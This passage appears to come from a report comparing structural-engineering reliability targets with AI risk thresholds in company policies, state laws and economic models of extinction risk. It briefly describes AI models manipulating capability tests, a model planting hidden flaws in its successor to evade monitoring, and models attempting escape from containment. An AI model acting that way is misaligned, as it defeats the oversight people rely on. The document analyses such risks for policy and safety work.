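before the ties can carry it. With the 1971 values, 7.2 kN/m², 5 metres and 25 kilonewtons per metre, the sag is 3.6 metres. This is more than the height of a typical storey, so the floor would land on the one below first. Longer spans don't change the picture, because the tie force rises only in proportion to the span and the sag stays at 72 per cent of it.

This calculation is too pessimistic. Ties in the other direction can carry half the load, and the 1971 force was for working stresses, which leave a reserve. If the reserve is 70 per cent, the sag falls to about 1.1 metres. Walls and the bending strength of the floor reduce it further. Even then, the connections at the columns have to bend through a large angle without breaking, and a rule that specifies only a force doesn't ensure that they can. Arup recommends limiting when designers may rely on tie forces, and Elkady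 and colleagues want the Eurocode rules updated to reflect recent research.

The record of damaged buildings is only modest evidence that ties prevent disproportionate collapse. Ronan Point shows what can happen without adequate ties, but it doesn't show that ties of 25 kilonewtons per metre would have saved the corner. Elkady and colleagues rate 14 of their 18 collapses as disproportionate, and in ten of these the initial damage was minor, so small failures can destroy large buildings. However, the list can't show how often ties prevent this, because a building that loses a column and stays up seldom becomes well known. A useful record would include every building that lost a support, with details of its ties. Controlled column removals, such as the test in *Robustness of a full-scale precast building structure after edge column failure* (Buitrago, Sagaseta and colleagues, 2024), can supply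 some of the missing evidence.

For a regular four-storey building with short spans, ties are a sensible requirement. They cost little, severe initial damage is unlikely, and a full analysis of each such building would be expensive for the risk it removes. The case for relying on ties alone is much weaker for a 15-storey office with columns 12 metres apart. The English class 2b rules allow it, although continuity can spread a collapse when spans are wide. The designer of such a building should at least check what happens when each column is removed.

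## Tiering AI thresholds by severity of harm

Structural codes grade a structure by the harm its failure would cause. Companies that build the most capable AI models also have graded safety rules, but they mostly grade a model by what it can do, and they have to add safeguards once it reaches a certain capability. The main company policies don't set a maximum acceptable yearly probability of disaster.

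### Levels based on capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and defines two levels in each area. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, for example by helping people with basic training to create known biological threats. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to severe harm, for example by helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

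OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition is the same for the High and Critical levels, so severity determines which dangers the company tracks, and capability determines the level. The levels also mix severity with likelihood. In biology, the High level concerns more frequent attacks of known kinds, while the Critical level concerns attacks that could kill millions. A consequence class leaves out likelihood and describes only what happens if the structure fails.

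The 2025 framework didn't specify the safeguards for Critical models, much as the Eurocode lacks a complete set of rules for CC4. It called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified them. On 7 August 2026 the company could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*.

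Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version). A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. A CB-2 model can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The definition of CB-2 includes severity, because the weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Other thresholds cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.

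At each threshold, Anthropic wants developers to make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic (2026) says its regular Risk Reports quantify risk, but the policy sets no numerical limit on that risk.

Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company mitigates that risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets each developer define its own risk tiers, mainly by capability, and decide which risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for this code and for California law, has three tiers for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when it accepts a remaining risk, but doesn't state a limit.

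### Laws that count deaths

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act each set a single threshold of harm instead of defining several classes. The California act covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought it closer to California's act.

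| Rules | What decides the level | Harm figure | Tolerable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and Critical levels | Capability | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| CB-1 and CB-2 | Capability and, for CB-2, severity | Comparable to COVID-19 for CB-2 | None |
| Critical capability levels | Capability | None | None |
| EU code of practice | Mainly capability, in tiers the developer defines | None | None; the developer sets its own criteria |
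| California | Harm, with one line | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None |
| New York, 2025 version | Harm, with one line | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None |

The Hyatt Regency collapse killed 114 people, more than twice California's threshold, and countries have reported over 7 million deaths from COVID-19. A single legal category therefore covers events whose death tolls differ by a factor of more than 60,000. No structural code would use the same reliability target across that range.

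The two Californian figures, $1 billion in damage and 50 deaths, equate one death with $20 million in damage. If OpenAI's definition means, say, 2,000 deaths or $200 billion, it equates one death with $100 million. Both values are far above the $2.83 million per death that the Life Quality Index gives for the United States, so property damage has to be very large before it counts as much as deaths.

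A harm figure that is reasonable for triggering a safety plan can be much too high as a condition for government intervention. California uses its figure to decide which risks a developer has to plan for. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported on a draft bill that would have limited government action against advanced models to cases of imminent, catastrophic risk. The article's headline gave a figure of 50 people. Critics objected that the draft let technology firms dictate acceptable death tolls. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates feared the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised a revision.

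### Proposals to state the risk directly

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed an alternative in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold limits the harm itself, for example by stating how much a model may raise the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is too much.

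*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of missing data by recommending that "good, not perfect" thresholds be set now. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues tried to estimate some of the missing numbers. They divided attacks into steps and asked experts to estimate, from a model's test scores, how it would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. They then combined the estimates by simulation.

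A very small version of such a model shows what it can and can't do. Suppose

yearly probability ≈ attempts × P(help) × P(success | help),

where P(help) is the chance that an attacker gets useful help from a model despite its safeguards. With 10 attempts a year, a 1 in 100 chance of getting help and a 1 in 100 chance that the help leads to success, the result is 1 in 1,000. If each of the three figures could be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 16. The true value might be 6 in 100,000 or 1.6 in 100.

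### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

There are strong reasons not to use such figures. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check them against. Unlike snow loads, attackers adapt to safeguards. Developers replace models within months, so experience with one model may be a poor guide to the next. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and Anthropic expects that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and a dangerous threshold. The company dropped this requirement because it couldn't confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques.

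Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right about the risk, but that is not an argument against a limit. A roof's failure probability also depends on its designers, and they use a target to decide how far to reduce it.

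The best reply to the practical objections is that even a rough estimate can settle some cases. Suppose a regulator tolerates a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year. The range of the estimate above is too wide to show whether the model passes. But if the safeguards failed half the time instead of 1 time in 100, the estimate would be 5 in 100 and its lower end about 3 in 1,000, so the model would fail even on favourable assumptions. Companies already judge probability whenever they decide that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and writing the figure down lets other people dispute it.

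Structural failure probabilities are also notional, but engineers calibrate them to a large stock of buildings with a good safety record. AI developers have no such record to calibrate against, and two of them could reach very different figures for the same model. For now, a stated probability is more useful for deciding which dangers need the strictest treatment than for certifying that a model is safe. This supports the order of work that Koessler and colleagues recommend.

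OpenAI has proposed thresholds that avoid the problem. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it wants industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would concern how reliably a developer can monitor its model's behaviour. Monitoring reliability is easier to test than the chance of a catastrophe, but it doesn't distinguish between a model that could kill 50 people and one that could kill millions.

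### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below only illustrates how the parts taken from structural codes could fit together. No developer or government uses it, and a committee writing a real one would have to justify every figure. The safety case in the last column is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is low enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases as part of the company's new process, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release.

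| Harm class | Deaths in one event | Other losses | Tolerable yearly probability, whole industry | Who checks the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Up to 50 | Up to $1 billion | 1 in 10 | The team that built the model |
| H2 | 50 to 5,000 | $1 billion to $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | A separate team in the company |
| H3 | 5,000 to 500,000 | $100 billion to $10 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | An outside organisation |
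| H4 | More than 500,000, or no clear limit | More than $10 trillion | None; a different method applies | An outside organisation and a public authority, before training |

As in EN 1990, the worse of the two kinds of loss decides the class. From H1 to H3, each class covers events 100 times as deadly as the one below and allows them a hundredth of the probability. At each class's upper boundary, the limit permits an average of five deaths a year, so the scheme gives no extra weight to deaths in large accidents.

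In H4, a developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that containment holds even if the model tries to escape. Calculating a very small probability wouldn't be enough. The authority would also decide whether anyone should build the model at all, much as the JCSS asks for a full analysis when the consequences are extreme.

Irreversible harm moves up one class. Every death is irreversible, so here the word means that people couldn't stop or repair the damage after noticing it. Engineers make a similar distinction between a floor that springs back and one that stays bent. OpenAI instead uses irreversibility to help decide whether to track a danger at all. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework therefore applies only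 to specific, named and measurable threats. The framework excludes a harm that builds up slowly and could in principle be repaired, even if nobody is likely to repair it in time. The illustrative scheme would still assign such a harm a class.

In one misuse scenario, a criminal group uses a model to break into the computer networks of a region's hospitals, which close for two weeks. Delayed treatment kills 300 people, and losses total $4 billion. Technicians can restore the systems from backups, so the event belongs in H2, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year. California's law would treat it as catastrophic. It is too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, although the model used might well be at the High level. If the attackers also permanently destroyed the backups and the patients' records, the event would move up to H3.

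A loss-of-control scenario is harder to classify. Suppose a model that writes much of a developer's training code plants hidden flaws in its successor, which can then evade monitoring. Anthropic has a threshold for this kind of sabotage because it could irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. A sensible scheme would classify the event by what it makes possible and put it in H4, even if nobody died at the time and the immediate harm was only in H1. American codes similarly put a hospital's power supply in the same category as the hospital, even if its failure would injure nobody directly.

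The weakness of this rule is that someone can imagine a way for almost any mishap to end in catastrophe. A committee could require a causal pathway that experts find plausible, as OpenAI does for the dangers it tracks. Assessors would still disagree about how far to trace the consequences, and this would matter more than it does for buildings, because a difference of one class here changes the permitted probability a hundredfold.

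### Per model, per developer or for the whole industry

A limit of 1 in 100,000 a year has no definite meaning until someone specifies what it applies to. Suppose 10 developers each have 8 models in use, and the risks are independent.

| The limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to | Yearly probability, whole industry | Probability over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | 8 in 10,000 | 3.9% |
| Each developer | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
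| The whole industry | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% |

If the limit applied to each release and developers replaced every model twice a year, the 160 releases would bring the total to 1.6 in 1,000. With a limit per model, a developer can also multiply its allowance by splitting one product into several models. A limit per developer lets the total grow with every new company.

Structural targets apply to each structure or member, so the expected number of collapses grows with the number of buildings. This is tolerable because the collapses are mostly separate and limited in size. An office worker is exposed to one office building at a time, whereas a pandemic or a global loss of control could reach everyone, whichever of the 80 models caused it. For such harms, each person is exposed to the combined risk from all the models. To limit that risk, a society has to set the total first and then divide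 it among the models. Equal shares would allow each model 1.25 in 10 million a year.

No developer can control the total risk from AI alone. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in 2026, arguing that society should care about the combined risk from all developers, and that the world might become less safe if one company paused while less careful ones continued. Under its policy, Risk Reports should still describe the absolute risk, but Anthropic may also use them to argue from marginal risk, which is the risk a company adds to what others already create.

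The argument from marginal risk can be correct for every company and still fail to limit the total risk. With a limit per developer, each of the 10 companies could argue that 90 per cent of the risk would remain if it closed, or more if its customers moved to its rivals. The total would stay at 1 in 10,000, ten times the intended limit for the industry. Marginal risk can help a company decide what to do in a bad situation, but it can't replace a common limit, just as an owner can't justify a weak roof by pointing out that the neighbours' roofs are weak too.

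Both companies restrict their use of this argument. Anthropic requires the approval of its board and of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed. OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Even if every company met that last condition, safeguards could still weaken with each careless release.

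### Who checks the developer?

For a CC3 structure, the 2002 Eurocode scheme recommends a design check by a different organisation. The AI companies' rules for outside checks depend more on each company's judgement. OpenAI will have third parties test a model's capabilities if it considers this warranted, and then only "when available and feasible".

Anthropic has more detailed rules. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, must see the Risk Report almost unredacted, and may publish their disagreements. But the company has to arrange a review only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information important for judging the risk. A model that crosses only CB-2 doesn't trigger this requirement, although it could help cause an event as bad as COVID-19. The trust can request a review in such a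 case, but scrutiny under this policy doesn't automatically rise with the severity of the harm.

An outside review also comes late and doesn't bind the company. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate. In Germany, by contrast, state law requires a *Prüfingenieur* (an independent checking engineer) for many buildings.

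Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation that would bring AI regulation closer to the model used in structural codes. The five elements of his proposal include independent auditors with "employee-like access" (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). The government could also block models that fail independent safety tests (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

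Much would depend on what the law told auditors to examine. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its own procedures. An auditor who checked only procedures at the Hyatt Regency could have seen the stamps on the drawings and missed the weak connection. Attacking an AI system's safeguards to see whether they hold is the equivalent of calculating the connection's strength.

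### A higher class needs stronger safeguards

New AI safeguards can add less protection than a higher class requires, just as KFI adds less reliability than the step between consequence classes implies. Suppose a new model moves from H2 to H3, where the permitted probability is 100 times lower. The developer adds a second filter, which catches 90 per cent of the dangerous requests that the first one misses, so the risk falls by a factor of 10 instead of 100. If both filters tend to miss the same requests and the second catches only half of those that get past the first, the risk halves.

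Anthropic's thresholds for weapons raise this concern. At CB-1, Anthropic commits to its ASL-3 protections, a package of filters, access controls and security measures. At CB-2, it commits to protections "at least as strong", applied to a wider range of uses. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes ASL-3 as the minimum at the company's chemical and biological thresholds. The minimum strength is therefore the same for known weapons and for those that could cause another pandemic. Anthropic may well do more in practice, and it recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard at CB-2, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards. But it doesn't commit to meeting its industry recommendations on its own.

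A developer can guard against this by setting a required level of performance for the safeguards in each class. OpenAI plans to give every safeguard a measurable efficacy threshold, though it doesn't derive these thresholds from a tolerable probability of harm. OpenAI says it also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the environments that contain them. If a Critical model escapes as often as a High one did, the additional safeguards haven't made up for its greater ability.

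## Whether cost-optimal targets carry over to catastrophic AI harms

The illustrative scheme for AI sets no tolerable probability for its highest harm class, H4. A committee could try to calculate one as Rackwitz did for structures, by adding safety until the next unit costs as much as the loss it prevents. The calculation needs a price for safety, the size of the loss, and a curve showing how spending lowers the failure probability. It also relies on conditions that hold for most buildings but may not hold for an AI system that could kill millions.

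### What the optimum takes for granted

| Assumption | Office building | Catastrophic AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody rebuilds after a failure | Usually true | False for extinction, doubtful for a lasting loss of control |
| The loss has a known limit | The building, its occupants and its neighbours | Unclear, especially if future generations count |
| Spending lowers Pf along a known curve | Tests and load records support part of the curve | Nobody has measured the curve |
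| Losses average out over many structures | True of ordinary collapses | False if one event reaches everyone |
| Other measures deal with gross errors | Checking and inspection | Outside checks depend largely on the developer |
| Past designs can calibrate the result | A large stock with a good record | No comparable record |

Smaller AI harms fit the assumptions better. In the earlier hospital cyberattack example, technicians restore the systems, the loss is about $4 billion, and similar attacks are common enough to provide some data. Minimising expected cost is a reasonable starting point for harms like this.

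The lack of rebuilding matters less to the algebra than one might expect. For a single building that nobody replaces, the designer minimises CI·p + H·Pf/(γ + ω), and the optimum is

−dPf/dp = CI(γ + ω) / H.

This is almost the same condition as for the office building, except that H now has to include everything lost for good. The larger difference is that extinction would leave nobody to revise the safety rule, as a committee can revise a building code after a collapse.

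Averaging across many buildings matters more. If a country has a million office buildings, each with a yearly failure probability of 1 in 10,000, about 100 collapse every year. The total rarely differs from that by more than 20 per cent, so the expected loss is close to the actual loss. A yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all million buildings at once has the same expected loss, but the country loses nothing in most centuries and may be unable to recover if the collapse happens.

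### A loss a million times larger

Suppose a failure of the office building cost $40 trillion, a million times the original C0 + H, while one more unit of p still cost $300,000. The condition for the optimum then gives a β of 6.30. The extra strength costs $1.3 million, or 13 per cent of C0.

| Case | Optimal p | Yearly β | Yearly Pf | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original office | 3.29 | 3.71 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | $4,100 |
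| Loss a million times larger | 7.71 | 6.30 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $5,900 |
| The same loss with a fat tail | 73.6 | 5.63 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁹ | $370,000 |

In this calculation, the owner can almost eliminate the risk of a $40 trillion disaster for the price of a modest refurbishment, because the tails of the lognormal distributions thin very quickly. Doubling the strength of the original office divides its failure probability by about 35,000.

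The last row assumes a fatter tail. The failure probability is still 1 in 10,000 at p = 3.29, but above that it falls only in proportion to 1/p³, so doubling the strength divides the probability by eight. The best design now needs about $21 million of extra strength, twice the cost of the rest of the building, and its expected loss is over 60 times that of the lognormal design.

The designer could not determine by measurement which tail is right, because a failure probability of 1.5 in 10 billion a year means one failure in nearly 7 billion years, longer than the Earth has existed. For AI, the choice of curve would be even more arbitrary, because nobody has established what p stands for. More filters, more testing and better containment might each follow a different curve.

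### A risk that spending on p can't reduce

We can add a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of failure that doesn't depend on p. In a building, it could come from a gross error, and in an AI system, from a dangerous ability that none of the developer's tests can detect.

This adds $400 a year to the expected loss for the original office, about a tenth of the $4,100 from ordinary failures. For the $40 trillion loss, it adds $400 million a year, about 68,000 times the $5,900 that remains after optimisation. The optimal p doesn't change in either case, as with the gross errors in the earlier office example.

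For the larger loss, the target is therefore still the optimal value of p, but it reflects almost none of the danger. Reducing p further could save at most $5,900 a year, while halving the fixed risk would save $200 million. The owner would do better to spend on checking, containment or a different design. If none of these works, the building is justified only if its benefits exceed $400 million a year.

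### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A very small calculated risk always comes with a fixed risk of this kind, because the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the probability of a catastrophe X as

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A),

where A means that the argument for safety is sound and ¬A that it is flawed. A safety report gives only P(X|A). Suppose that figure is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is then just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate.

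Under the same assumptions about flaws, the yearly failure probability in the $40 trillion example rises from 1.5 in 10 billion to about 1 in a million, and the expected loss rises from $5,900 to $40 million a year.

Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that 1 in 1,000 is an optimistic estimate of how often flaws occur. One statistical study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. Models can also leave out something important. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium.

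The main test case is particle accelerators, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis estimated the risk from an American accelerator at below 2 in a billion a year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong. The accelerator had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although observers can exist only on planets that have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was even lower, below 1 in a trillion a year.

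*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. The chance that someone has made a mistake is so much larger that this figure gives almost no information about the risk.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary risks, a mistake could just as well make an estimate too high as too low, but an estimate of 1 in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall. The formula's weak point is P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which they admit is very hard to estimate. If it were only 1 in a million, the total would be 2 in a billion, and the correction would hardly matter. The formula therefore gives a good reason to distrust a tiny estimate, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

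Adding a second, independent argument helps much more than making the first more precise. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both will be flawed in only one case in a million. The benefit shrinks if the arguments share an assumption, as it does when two engineers check the same drawings. Two tests of an AI model aren't independent if the model can recognise and manipulate both.

### Losses without an upper limit

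The $40 trillion example uses a fixed loss, but if the possible loss has no limit, the expected loss may not be finite. Suppose a loss of $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 yearly probability, and each tenfold larger loss is a tenth as likely. Each size of loss then adds $1 billion to the expected yearly loss, so the total grows without limit. If each tenfold larger loss is instead a twentieth as likely, each contribution is half the previous one and the total is $2 billion.

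Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that economists can end up in the unlimited case simply because they have too little data. His "dismal theorem" starts from a standard measure of welfare,

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η),

where C is consumption and η measures risk aversion. One more unit of consumption then adds C^(−η), which rises without limit as people approach destitution.

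Suppose the logarithm of future consumption, ln C, is normally distributed, and an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η). If the standard deviation of ln C is known, the expected value of that extra unit is finite. If people have to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations, their uncertainty turns the normal distribution into Student's t-distribution, whose tails fall only as a power of the distance from the centre. As ln C falls, the value of an extra unit rises exponentially, which is faster than the probability shrinks. The expected value is therefore infinite, however many observations there are, and people should be willing to give up any amount today for one guaranteed unit in the future.

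Weitzman limits the loss with a figure like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole, so he doesn't recommend giving up everything. The results depend heavily on that figure, which nobody knows.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), illustrates what those conditions imply. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact is 10 to the power of minus one million. He considers this unrealistic and would treat zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. He also found that the distribution of past collapses in consumption didn't have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply.

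Nordhaus's other objection is that the theorem contains no policy. If nobody can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they don't affect the choice between policies, however terrible they are. The fixed risk in the office example doesn't affect the choice of p for the same reason. But society can choose not to build an AI system, so the system's worst outcomes still count in deciding whether to build it.

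Robert Pindyck, writing in the same 2011 symposium as Nordhaus and Weitzman, also rejected unlimited marginal utility. He argued that if marginal utility has a limit, the expected value is finite even with fat tails, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman (2011) responded that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particular form.

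Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree mainly about which possibilities policymakers should consider, and less about the evidence or the theory. Choosing those possibilities is harder for AI, because past economic disasters can't show how bad a new technology could be. Still, the replies are convincing that an analysis needs some finite value for the worst case, since no society acts as if any chance of ruin outweighed everything else.

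### How much risk could growth justify?

An extreme loss also has to be compared with the benefits of taking the risk. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. Jones, a Stanford economist, uses the same measure of welfare as Weitzman but adds a constant, so that being alive is better than being dead. With η = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, it becomes

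u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

Welfare is now 6, and even infinite consumption can't raise it above 7. Extinction would eliminate all 6, while greater wealth can add at most 1, and ordinary growth would deliver part of that anyway.

In the main version, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and the risk of extinction comes immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10 per cent, or consumption becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking:

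| Risk aversion η | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When η is 2 or more, higher consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer lives justify a large one because they are the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction. Discounting the future less can lower or raise the highest acceptable risk. With η = 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers that risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lives don't get longer, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if they do.

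These figures compare AI at a given risk with never having AI, so they show when to reject it altogether and are not target reliabilities. A 4.9 per cent risk isn't a sensible design target if another year of safety work could bring it down to 2 per cent. Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out safety investment and the option to delay. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and notes that many people would consider extinction worse.

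### The cost of waiting

Delaying AI also has downsides, including lost lives. About 60 million people die worldwide each year, so if AI could halve the death rate, a year's delay would mean that about 30 million people die who could otherwise have lived longer. One percentage point of extinction risk corresponds to about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive.

Adding a waiting period to Jones's model, with η = 2 and 10 per cent growth, gives the extinction risk that would do as much harm as the delay:

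| Delay | If AI doubles life expectancy | If AI only raises consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 10 years | 5.8% | 1.6% |

If ten years of safety work halved the risk, waiting would be worthwhile when the initial risk exceeded about 10 per cent assuming the longer lives, or about 3 per cent without them. These figures are biased towards early deployment because they assume death rates fall as soon as society adopts AI. In practice, new treatments first need trials, factories and doctors.

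*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an online extension of Jones's model, adds a pause for safety research. It also allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given and looks for the best level of safety spending. This is closer to Rackwitz's problem. The extinction risk after spending x is

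δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ the share that spending can remove, and a its effectiveness. The baseline has a 1 per cent risk at the end of ten years. Spending can remove half of it, and one year's entire GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones values an average American life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

The optimum is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. Unlimited spending could lower it only to 0.5 per cent. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent.

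Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs but zero in a third, mainly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying he can't give the exact figure.

The result depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. Replacing $10 million with the American societal willingness to pay of $2.83 million lowers the baseline answer from 15.8 per cent of GDP to about 2 per cent. Even that is a large sum, which supports Shulman and Thornley's argument in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks, even without counting distant generations.

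The model's main weakness is the shape of δ(x). Nobody has measured φ or a, and Jones's wide ranges reflect that uncertainty but don't remove it. The model gives good reason to reject zero as the default, but only weak support for any particular percentage.

### Several catastrophes at once

Efforts to prevent AI catastrophes also compete for money with efforts to prevent pandemics and nuclear war. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that society shouldn't necessarily prevent every catastrophe, even if preventing each one would be worth the cost when considered alone.

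Jones's welfare function can illustrate this. Suppose two independent catastrophes each have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and preventing either costs 30 per cent of consumption. If only one of them existed, prevention would raise expected welfare from 5.4 to 5.57. With both present, the results are:

| Policy | Expected welfare |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 4.86 |
| Prevent one | 5.01 |
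| Prevent both | 4.50 |

Preventing both is worse than doing nothing, because the second 30 per cent comes from people who are already much poorer. A rule for AI has to account for this effect if the cost reaches several per cent of GDP, whereas building codes can ignore it because strengthening one office hardly changes what a country can afford. Measures that reduce more than one risk, such as better defences against engineered pandemics, are also worth more than an assessment of AI alone would show.

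### Three ways to decide

One response is to put a finite value on the worst case and optimise as usual. At Jones's $10 million per life, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, though the value per life is probably too high for poorer countries and the total leaves out future generations. Removing a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 would then be worth up to $800 billion a year. This method makes the trade-offs visible, but its result is only as reliable as the probability estimate. If the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the value of removing it ranges from $80 billion to $80 trillion a year.

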